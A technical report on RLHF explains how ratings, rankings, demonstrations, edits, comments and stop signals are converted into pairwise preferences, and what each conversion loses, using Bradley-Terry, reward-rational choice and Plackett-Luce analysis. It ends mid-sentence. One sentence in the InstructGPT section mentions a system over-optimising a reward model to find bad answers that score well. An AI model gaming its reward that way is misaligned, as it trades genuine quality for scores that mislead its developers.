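# Reducing diverse human feedback to pairwise preferences: what is lost when training AI systems

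## Forms of human feedback and how each becomes a pairwise preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system when nobody can specify the desired behaviour as a formula or program. People judge or amend samples of the system's behaviour. A second model learns from this feedback to predict how good people would find a behaviour, and developers then train the system to behave in ways that get high predicted scores. Early work applied the method to simulated robots and video games, and since 2022 it has been a standard stage in training chatbots.

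People can give feedback by writing an example, correcting a draft, ranking several drafts, awarding marks, leaving a comment or pressing stop. Training pipelines tend to store this feedback as pairwise preferences, which are records that someone judged one of two outputs or behaviours better than the other. A conversion is any rule that turns another form of feedback into one or more such records. Some conversions lose very little and others lose most of what the person conveyed, depending on how training uses the records.

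### From judgements to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes a three-stage pipeline and traces it to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate such answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000. Those rankings were used to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good people find the response. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher,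 with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. The penalty matters because a reward model is only an approximation, and a system that optimises against it without restraint can find bad answers that score well.

After the imitation stage, everything the contractors conveyed had to be reduced to one number per response. Besides ranking responses, they gave them an overall mark from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as hallucination, harmful advice or failure to follow the instruction. The formula that trained the reward model doesn't include the marks or the boxes.

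### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward model to pairs requires an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which carries the names of two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

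where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Take rewards of 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is about 0.73, so people should choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B. A surprising choice therefore changes the rewards more than an expected one.

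Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. They counted a tie as half a vote for each behaviour and dropped pairs from the data when a person judged them incomparable.

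The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so pairwise choices cannot show whether both outputs were excellent or both were dreadful. The size of the difference can be estimated only from how often one output is chosen over the other, because a single recorded choice looks the same whether the preference was slight or overwhelming. If one output is chosen 95 times in 100, the implied difference is about 3; if it is chosen 73 times in 100, the difference is about 1.

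*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and takes the same pairs as input, so it also lacks any information lost in converting feedback to pairs.

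### The forms of feedback and their usual conversions

In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs, and in a ranking, they put several in order. A rating is a score for one output, and an approval button is a rating with two values. For all of these, the person only has to look and judge. A demonstration takes more work because the person produces the desired behaviour from scratch. In a correction (called an edit when it is made to text), the person changes what the system did. People can also comment on an output, describe the features they want outputs in general to have, or switch the system off partway through. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that looking and judging is the least demanding for the person but often gives less dense information than behaviour the person produces.

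The table gives the usual rule for converting each form of feedback, or the nearest thing to one. The right-hand column matters because a pairwise preference is supposed to record a judgement between two things, and in several rows nobody made that judgement.

| Feedback | Pair that results | Did a person weigh the two against each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Chosen output beats the other | Yes |
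| Ranking | Each item beats every item below it | Yes, in making the ranking |
| Ratings | Higher-rated output beats a lower-rated one; the gap drops out | Not necessarily |
| Demonstration | Demonstration beats random behaviour or an output of the model | No |
| Correction or edit | Corrected version beats the original | In effect, by changing it |
| Written comment | No settled rule; a revised output may beat the original | Rarely |
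| Description of features | One set of features beats another | Only in the abstract |
| Approval button | Approved output beats a disapproved one, if both exist | No |
| Switching off | Stopping beats carrying on | In effect, by stopping it |

Feedback does not have to be converted into pairs to train a reward model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on six forms of simulated feedback. It converted comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and preferences between features into pairs, but kept ratings and descriptions as numbers and trained the reward model to predict them directly.

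### One email through each conversion

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. The draft is clear and polite until the last sentence, which threatens to withhold the rent. She does not want the threat, because her lease comes up for renewal next month, and she would rather ask for a repair date.

The assistant might offer a second draft and let her choose. If she picks the one without the threat, the record holds two complete emails and a label showing which she chose. If that draft is also shorter and opens more warmly, the record doesn't show whether she chose it for its length, its warmth or the missing threat. Kaufmann and colleagues report research in which reward models trained on comparisons credited the wrong feature because each label carries so little information. Even where the interface lets her answer "much better", the strength of her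 preference may be lost. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an early chatbot project that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) explains that preferences are reduced this way because a chosen item and a rejected item are easier to optimise than the difference between them.

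If an annotator ranks four drafts, the conversion yields six pairs, which preserve the order if the pipeline keeps them all. The ranking itself never recorded how much better one draft was than another. However, the pairs no longer show that they came from one sitting and one prompt. This caused trouble for InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, producing 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled these into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their loss.

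Ratings lose more information. Say the tenant marks the four drafts 9, 8, 8 and 3 out of 10, with the 3 going to the draft that contains the threat. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a well-known open chat model, takes the response with the highest mean score as the preferred one and draws the rejected one at random from the other three. The draw is random to keep the data varied and make the training task harder, which is a sensible aim. Zephyr's scores came from GPT-4 rather than people, but the rule works the same way on the tenant's marks. It may pair the 9 with an 8 or with the 3, and the two records would have the same form, even though one reflects a quibble and the other a draft she would never send. The two drafts that aren't picked are discarded, along with her marks for them. Zephyr's scores were also averages over criteria such as honesty and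 helpfulness, so a pair doesn't show on which criterion the rejected response fell short.

Now suppose she gives up on the assistant and writes the email herself. Her email is a demonstration, and the designer has to supply a worse response to pair it with. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, matched clips of an agent's early play with random clips from a human expert's games and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. Each pair of clips due for human judgement therefore yielded two more pairs without taking any more human time. Metz and colleagues matched demonstrations with random behaviour, which in their experiments worked better than matching them with mediocre play. For text, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, labelled a person's few examples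 as better than the outputs of the current model and its earlier versions. They also added some pairs in which a later version's output was labelled as better than an earlier version's. No person looked at those added pairs, which rest on the assumption that the model improves as it trains.

The tenant chose her own email from all the emails she might have written, and formal work on feedback treats that whole set of options as part of what she communicated. A pairwise preference keeps only one of the alternatives. If that alternative is gibberish, a reward model can fit the pair merely by preferring English. The label may also be wrong, because people do not always demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. If the tenant was tired and wrote two hasty lines, she might herself consider them worse than the assistant's draft without its last sentence.

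An edit preserves more of her feedback. She replaces the threat with a request for a repair date, and the edited email is recorded as preferred to the original. The preferred text contains her remedy, and comparing the two emails shows where the fault was, since they differ only in their last sentence. But an ordinary reward model gives each email one number, and the loss depends on the difference between the two numbers, with no term that singles out the sentence she changed. The pair also omits her reason for the edit. From this one pair, a model could learn that emails should end with a question just as easily as it could learn that this tenant needs to stay on good terms with her landlord.

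She could have given the reason in a comment: "Take out the threat about the rent, my lease is up for renewal. Just ask when they can fix it." The comment identifies the place, the reason and the remedy, and this form of feedback loses the most information when converted to a pairwise preference. One approach that Kaufmann and colleagues mention uses sentiment analysis to extract a more structured signal from language, which in this case would be that she was displeased. A designer can also have a model rewrite the draft based on the comment and record that the new version beats the old, which may preserve the remedy to the extent that the rewrite followed it. Some recent work keeps comments alongside the pairs. The training set of *EnGRICH* (2026) consists of 60,000 pairwise preferences, of which 12,000 also come with guidance derived from human critiques and the other 48,000 have only the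 outcome.

If she instead states a general rule, that emails to the landlord should never contain threats, her feedback covers emails nobody has drafted yet. Metz and colleagues handled such preferences by comparing one group of similar situations with another. When a pipeline reduces the rule to a preference between two particular emails, that generality is lost, and the reward model has to learn the rule from many examples.

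The thumbs-down button and the stop button provide the least material for building a pair. A thumbs-down on the first draft comes with no second draft to compare, so a designer must find an approved answer to the same request, and often there will be none. Lambert points to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns directly from such one-sided signals and so doesn't need pairs. If the tenant presses stop as the threat appears on the screen, one reading is that she preferred a half-written email to a finished one. That reading is true, but it omits when she lost patience, and she never indicated what should have come next. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAVRL* that collapsing feedback into preferences can obscure what is particular to each form, and that some forms cannot be converted at all. They instead model a stop by its timing, with the person becoming more likely to intervene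 as the system's mistakes accumulate.

### Why designers convert

Despite these losses, researchers had good reasons to start using pairwise comparisons. Christiano and colleagues wanted non-experts to teach behaviours that they could recognise but not perform, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. They showed people two clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. They wrote that they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They reported this from experience and gave no figures. Later writers have sometimes overstated this as a claim that comparisons vary less from one person to another, but the original claim was about consistency in general.

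In simulated robotics tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons did much better than one trained to predict scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. In Atari games, neither was consistently better. Both kinds of label came from the simulator's true reward rather than from people, so the result supports comparisons as a training target but doesn't show how well people can give scores. Annotation experiments have since measured how often people's ratings and comparisons of the same outputs disagree.

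Researchers recognised early that a choice between two options carries little information, at most one bit. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that preference feedback yields a few hundred bits per hour of human time, which was one of their reasons for adding demonstrations. For language models, comparisons looked more attractive, because writing a good answer takes far longer than picking one. Liu and colleagues add that qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness are hard to define through a single correct response, though people can readily say which of two responses has more of them.

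The remaining reason is practical, since converting all feedback to pairs lets designers train on it with a single loss. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, let people teach a robot arm by guiding it through a task, pushing it when it went wrong or ranking its attempts. They trained one reward model on all three by requiring it to score the person's input above nearby alternatives, which for a demonstration were slightly distorted copies of the same movement. Without a common form, a designer who has marks, edits and comparisons must decide how much weight to give each, and a poor weighting can let one source dominate. Baur and colleagues avoid both the common form and the hand-set weights by giving each kind of feedback its own probability model, but this is considerably more complex than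 using a single logistic loss.

Merging the judgements of people who disagree causes a different kind of loss. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a single reward model had to represent them all. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* rightly lists as separate presumptions that one model can represent many users and that pairs are an adequate basis for values. Merging would cause problems even if everyone supplied perfect scores with reasons attached, so it is separate from the loss of information in conversion, which occurs even with only one tenant and one email. From here on, this report considers only the losses from conversion.

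## Formal analysis: what each form of feedback says about the reward

Measuring what feedback loses when it is converted to pairwise preferences requires an account of what it contained. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes one that covers most forms of feedback, and much of the later literature builds on it. The paper treats every piece of feedback as a choice, in which the person preferred one option to others. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, and someone who demonstrates a route could have taken another. Most of these choices had far more than two options, and the framework makes it possible to work out what a pair leaves out.

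### Reward-rational choice

For each form of feedback, the framework needs a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set contains the options the person chose from, including any that were not displayed. The grounding function maps each option to the trajectory it refers to, a sequence of states and actions that for a language model is usually a whole response. This mapping is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a sentence of feedback or a button press is not a trajectory.

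Write C for the choice set, ψ for the grounding function and r for the reward. The probability that the person picks option c* is then

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. If an option is compatible with many trajectories, as an instruction usually is, the formula uses their average reward. With two options and β = 1, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

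Jeon and colleagues justify the exponentials with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the probability distribution above is the one that adds no further assumptions. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

The learner starts with a prior probability P(r) for each possible reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule:

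P(r | c*) ∝ P(c* | r, C) · P(r).

If the person is perfectly rational, the update becomes a set of inequalities requiring the chosen option to have at least as much reward as every other option in C. The learner discards any reward function that violates one of them. To combine different forms of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities together, each with its own choice set, grounding and β. Different forms of feedback can therefore share a common format without being reduced to pairs. However, the sum for a demonstration runs over every possible trajectory and is usually too large to compute exactly.

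These are the choice sets and groundings that Jeon and colleagues assign to the main forms of feedback:

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's path, bent smoothly by that push |
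| Off | Switching off or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the path the robot was going to take |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, equally likely |
| Initial state | Every state in which people could have left the environment | All past trajectories that end in that state, equally likely |
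| Reward or punishment | Rewarding or punishing | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

Ratings fit the choice formula awkwardly. Metz and colleagues describe a rating as a choice among marks for one trajectory, with a grounding that maps every mark to that trajectory. This gives every mark the same reward, so the formula can't distinguish a 9 from a 3 without a further rule that relates marks to rewards.

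### Demonstrations and comparisons in a gridworld

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the framework with a gridworld, a board of squares on which a robot walks from a start square to a goal with a rug in the way. The reward has unknown weights for going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. In the comparison, the person sees two paths that both end at the goal and picks the one that stays off the rug. This choice rules out every reward function that rewards going on the rug. It gives no information about the goal's weight, which cancels out of the difference between the two rewards because both paths reach the goal.

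In the demonstration, the person steers the robot around the rug to the goal, when she could have chosen paths that never reach the goal or that graze the rug. Her choice therefore rules out reward functions in which the rug or dirt is good, or the goal is bad. If each reward function is a direction in three-dimensional space, the comparison eliminates half of the directions and the demonstration eliminates at least seven eighths.

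A simpler version of the example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when a designer converts the demonstration to a pair. This version leaves out the dirt and has only four paths, which go around the rug or across it and either reach the goal or stop short. Crossing the rug lowers the reward by 2. Reaching the goal adds either 2 or nothing, and the learner considers these equally likely. The person, with β = 1, demonstrates the path that goes around the rug and reaches the goal. If the goal adds 2, the four paths have rewards of 2, 0, 0 and −2, and she had a 78% chance of choosing that path. If the goal adds nothing, the chance was 44%. By Bayes' rule, her demonstration raises the probability that the goal matters from 50% to 64%.

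| Alternative to her path | Chance of her choice if the goal matters | Chance if it doesn't | Updated probability that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three other paths | 0.78 | 0.44 | 64% |
| Across the rug, reaches the goal | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Around the rug, stops short | 0.88 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Across the rug, stops short | 0.98 | 0.88 | 53% |

The information a pair preserves depends on which rejected path the designer picks. The pair in the third row preserves everything the demonstration revealed about the goal, but gives no information about the rug because both paths avoid it. The second row preserves what the demonstration revealed about the rug but not about the goal. The last pair gives information about both but can't separate them, since a person might have rejected that path for either reason. Pairing the demonstration with every alternative would keep all the inequalities,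 but practical pipelines pair it with only one or a few.

We can also measure the loss in bits. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits, while the answer to a comparison carries at most one. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to prove how many comparisons it takes to recover a ranking. A demonstrated path of ten moves, each in one of four directions, is a choice among more than a million paths and could carry up to 20 bits. Much of that information has nothing to do with the reward, because many paths would be equally good evidence of the same preferences. But a pair made from a demonstration often carries much less than one bit. If the learner is already 99% sure that a person's demonstration will beat random behaviour, the label carries only about 0.08 bits on average. The record still includes the whole demonstration, but the pairwise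 formula takes the two items as given and models only which of them won.

A large choice set helps only if the person chooses well from it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who were equally rational in every form of feedback. Demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, but well-chosen comparisons gave more when it was low. A careless demonstrator with many options will often choose one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can limit the same person to two options that differ in something important. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, because a learner that overestimates it treats people's mistakes as preferences. In a study with seven users, they made demonstrating hard by having the controls slip. Estimating β from each user's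 other answers led to better learned rewards than setting it to 1.

They also change the choice set for demonstrations. Where chance affects what happens next, nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance, so they model a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time. This changes the formula, but the comparison with pairs stays the same because each step is still a choice among all the actions.

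### Corrections and stops

Suppose someone pushes a robot arm 10 centimetres further from a laptop. On the full reading, she could have pushed it by any amount in any direction, so her choice implies that 10 centimetres was better than both 5 and 20. Jeon and colleagues describe a second reading, called improvement, in which the choice set contains only the original path and the new one. This implies only that 10 centimetres was better than none, which would also be true of someone who would have liked 50. The usual conversion of a correction to a pair is this second reading. It keeps the fact that the new path beats the old one but discards the fact that she stopped at 10 centimetres.

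Reducing the tenant's edit in the earlier example to a pair loses similar information. She could have deleted or softened the threat instead of replacing it with a request for a repair date. If those were real options, her edit is evidence that she preferred the request to both. The pair records only that she preferred it to the threat, and she may also have preferred an email with neither to the one with the threat. The full reading is harder to apply to text than to a robot arm because nobody can list all the edits a person might have made.

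Even the full reading of a correction leaves part of the reward unknown. In the rug gridworld, every path that a push could produce still ends at the goal, so a correction shows that the rug is bad but nothing about the goal.

How much information is lost when an off-switch press is converted to a pairwise preference depends on what options the person is assumed to have. Jeon and colleagues assume she either stops the robot or does nothing. That is already a choice between two trajectories, so conversion loses nothing. Ghosal and colleagues assume she can see the planned path and chooses where to stop it. With 16 possible stopping points, her choice could carry four bits. Comparing only the stopped path with the full one gives at most one bit and leaves out why she stopped there rather than two steps earlier.

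### Feedback that resists conversion

Some feedback, such as the instruction "Do not go into the water", refers to a set of trajectories rather than two particular ones. If a designer pairs a trajectory that obeys with one that disobeys, the label might well be false. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction, but the person may prefer one that gets its feet wet and arrives. The formula compares the average reward of the trajectories that fit the instruction with the averages for other instructions, and an average doesn't determine the order of any two trajectories in the sets. Jeon and colleagues point out that if the person had wanted the robot to stay still, she would have said so. A learner can infer this only if it considers what else she could have said, and a pair of trajectories doesn't include that information.

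The state of a room can be evidence too. If the shortest route to the door crosses a carpet with no footprints, people have presumably been walking around it, and a newly installed robot should probably do the same. The choice set is every state in which they could have left the room. Nobody saw them walking, and they weren't trying to communicate anything, so to build a pair a designer would have to invent a trampled carpet and a history of how each carpet reached its state. A thumbs-down is also hard to turn into a pair, because the natural alternative is the behaviour the person expected, which may exist only in their head. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which generalises pairs to partial orderings, but even these have no encoding for physical corrections, language or the initial state.

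While developing the framework, Jeon and colleagues noticed that when a system accepts several forms of feedback, a person's choice of form is itself evidence about the reward. They call this meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a form, with a probability that increases with the average reward of the behaviour it would lead to. She then picks a particular piece of feedback within that form. A separate parameter, β₀, describes how rational the first choice is.

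They tested the idea in a gridworld with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction ran through the lava, so switching off was the better choice. A learner that used meta-choice took this into account and became more confident that lava was bad than one that looked only at the switching off. In another layout, the person corrected the path when she could have stopped the robot, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. The learner that used meta-choice had lower regret, meaning it lost less reward by acting on what it had learned. Its advantage grew with β₀ and vanished at β₀ = 0, where the choice of feedback form is random.

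A dataset of pairs omits all of this unless someone also records which form of feedback produced each pair and which others were on offer. But inferring the reward from a person's choice of form can also mislead the learner. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, regret was high when people chose the form at random but the learner assumed they had a reason. They recommend dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose forms of feedback poorly. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) reached a similar conclusion about the assumption that people choose their actions in order to teach. They proved that a literal interpretation is more robust when the learner doesn't know whether the person is trying to teach.

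### What unlimited data would reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what each source of feedback would reveal about the reward given infinite data, rather than how much one piece of feedback reveals. Even infinite data can't distinguish between reward functions that produce identical feedback. For each source, they identified which reward functions are indistinguishable in a fixed environment.

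Demonstrations by a perfectly rational person show only which actions are best. They can't distinguish two reward functions that agree on the best actions, however much they disagree about the others. Demonstrations by someone with a known, finite β are more revealing, because the frequency of each inferior action shows how much worse it is. The main remaining ambiguity is called potential shaping. It replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

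R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state and γ is the rate at which later rewards count for less. Along any path, the added terms cancel except at the start, so they change when the reward arrives but not which action is best. Noisy demonstrations also can't show how an action's reward divides among its chance outcomes, as long as the average is the same.

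Noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward. Suppose people can compare any two trajectory fragments, including single steps and an empty fragment, and err exactly as the formula predicts. Unlimited comparisons then determine the reward of every step that can occur. Choice frequencies give the differences in reward, as before, and comparisons with the empty fragment, whose reward is zero, fix the absolute level.

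Most pipelines compare whole responses, and comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward less fully. They cannot rule out some potential shaping, and they leave the reward unconstrained for steps that the system can never reach. Exact numerical scores for whole trajectories would add only the overall level, so in this idealised setting the choice between ratings and comparisons matters far less than one might expect.

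The result depends on people making mistakes. If they always picked the better trajectory, each pair would come out the same way every time, so even unlimited comparisons would reveal the order of the trajectories but generally not the differences in reward between them. Skalse and colleagues show that this can be inadequate where outcomes depend on chance, because the best choice may then depend on whether an even chance of the best outcome is worth more than a middling one for certain. For most other sources of feedback, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the system only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where it learned.

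These conditions are demanding, because each pair must come up many times and errors must follow the formula, becoming rarer as the gap in reward grows. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers what happens when errors depend on attention instead. If a person doesn't attend at all to the relevant difference between two outputs, the label is independent of the judgement they would have made on reflection. It therefore carries no information about which output was better or by how much, and collecting more such labels doesn't help.

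*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares unlimited and limited feedback, assuming perfectly rational people. It proves that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while demonstrations reveal only how the best trajectories compare with others from the same starting point, and stops concern only what lies further along a single path. With only five pieces of feedback, however, demonstrations left the smallest set, because each one implies many inequalities. The paper's model counts a correction as a single inequality between the new path and the old, so the result for five pieces of feedback probably understates what a correction could reveal on the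 full reading.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let a learner choose its own queries in a set of gridworlds. Demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. But how much comparisons teach depends heavily on their quality. In another gridworld with lava, Larian and colleagues found that emergency stops taught more than comparisons when they picked both at random, because two random paths rarely differed in their contact with lava.

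None of this supports converting demonstrations to pairs. With unlimited data, comparisons are powerful because the learner can ask about any two trajectories. In a pair made from a demonstration, the demonstration is always the preferred trajectory, so even unlimited pairs of this kind reveal no more than the demonstrations did.

However, preserving the original forms of feedback could help only to a limited extent. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity if neither contains all the information in the other. They add that most sources appear to have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so feedback from several environments may help more. Larian and colleagues give an example with two gridworlds that have the same features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in one does not rule out reward functions that would fail in the other.

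### When the assumed choice set is wrong

The full reading draws conclusions from options that nobody saw the person consider, which is both its strength and its weakness. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

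They simulated such errors in gridworlds and measured how much reward the learner lost compared with one given the true choice set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error they examined, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to behaviour. When the person could give the best possible demonstration and the learner's choice set merely included some extra options, the learner did slightly better on average, with a mean loss of −0.04. When the best demonstration was one of the extra options, which the person could not have given, the mean loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the learner's choice set also left out some options that the person did have. A few very large losses account for most of that last figure, the worst of them nearly 25. In these cases the person had picked the least bad of several poor paths, but every alternative in the learner's choice set was better than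 hers, so the learner inferred that she wanted to spend a long time walking through lava.

A more natural error had a similar effect. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only paths that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". The best path in that gridworld avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The learner treated this path as one the person had considered and rejected, so it inferred a badly wrong reward, with a loss of 0.67.

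A designer's assumption about which options a person could have chosen will never be exactly right. Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest erring towards a large set of options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. They imagine someone who is using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee and can't avoid spilling three quarters of it. If the robot assumes she could have produced any movement, it will infer that she wanted to spill. They prove that, for perfectly rational people, a learner that assumes too many options can at worst become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing.

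The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a large set did no harm when the person could give the best demonstration, but their figures show a loss when she couldn't. Jonnavittula and Losey are concerned with people who can't give the best demonstration, and for those people the smaller set is probably better.

This is the best argument for converting demonstrations into pairs, since a pair is the smallest choice set from which one can learn anything and so seems the cautious option. The guarantee holds, however, only if the person could have produced the rejected item. Anyone can produce random behaviour, so it is safe to pair a demonstration with it, but the learner gains little information. Pairing the demonstration with a capable model's output is more informative, but the person may have been unable to write anything as good. If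 so, the label is false, and the learner makes the same mistake as the robot with the coffee.

Designers can also be cautious without reducing the choice set to two options. Jonnavittula and Losey compared each demonstration with several similar or simpler movements, such as the same movement with fewer joystick inputs. Ten people then taught a robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from performing properly. The method recovered their true objectives more accurately than one that assumed they could have done anything or one that considered only slightly distorted copies of their movements. Designers who keep the original feedback can revise the choice set in this way if it turns out to be wrong. If they keep only unlabelled pairs, they can't tell which pairs a person actually compared.

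## Statistical theory: splitting rankings and scores into pairs

Designers have limited data, so they also need to know how far a learned reward is likely to be from the truth after a few thousand judgements. Converting rankings or scores into pairs can add noise to the estimated reward, but more data reduces this noise. The conversion can also make the estimate inconsistent, meaning that it settles on a wrong answer even with unlimited data. Splitting a ranking into all of its pairs adds a little noise, while keeping only some of the pairs can make the estimate inconsistent. With numerical scores, taking differences between responses can reduce or increase the error.

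### A ranking of four as six pairs

The usual model of rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its weight, w = exp(r), where r is its reward. If someone ranks four drafts in the order A, B, C, D, the probability of that ranking is

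P(A, B, C, D) = w(A)/(w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(B)/(w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(C)/(w(C) + w(D)).

With only two items, the Plackett-Luce formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. If four items have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3, or about 20%.

A designer can train a reward model on the whole ranking by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability. Alternatively, the designer can split the ranking into six pairs (A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D) and add up their Bradley-Terry losses. This amounts to multiplying six probabilities as if the person had made six separate judgements. For the weights above, the product is about 17% rather than 20%.

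The mismatch is larger when the drafts are equally good. Each of the 24 possible rankings then has a probability of 1/24, but multiplying the six pairwise probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/64. Six yes-or-no answers can combine in 64 ways, and 40 of these contain a loop, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can produce. A ranking of four drafts therefore carries at most about 4.6 bits, even though the loss has six terms that could carry one bit each.

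OpenAI split its contractors' rankings in this way for InstructGPT. A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, yet every answer appears in eight of its 36 pairs. This repetition helps to explain why the reward model overfitted until the researchers averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs. For a ranking of K answers, that loss is

loss = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

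where the sum runs over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Averaging stops a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. But it doesn't model the dependence between the pairs, and it gives the two rankings equal weight even though the longer one can carry about four times as much information.

### What splitting costs

Splitting works better than this mismatch might suggest. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the chance that A ranks above B is w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)), whatever else is on the list. Each pair on its own therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and only the assumption of independence is wrong. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that fitting all the pairs is equivalent to choosing rewards so that each item's expected rank matches its average observed rank. Dependence between the pairs doesn't bias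 these average ranks.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared splitting rankings into pairs with using full rankings, for reward models that are weighted sums of known features. They proved that, if people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, both estimates converge on the true reward, but the full-ranking estimate has lower variance once there is enough data. For limited data, they proved a tighter error bound for split rankings, but attributed this to their loose analysis of the full-ranking method. In their simulations, which used up to 500 rankings, the full-ranking estimate was more accurate, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

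The size of the loss follows from variance formulas that Han and Xu derive for large collections of items. When the items are equally good, the precision (one divided by the variance) that each ranking of K items adds to an item's estimated reward is

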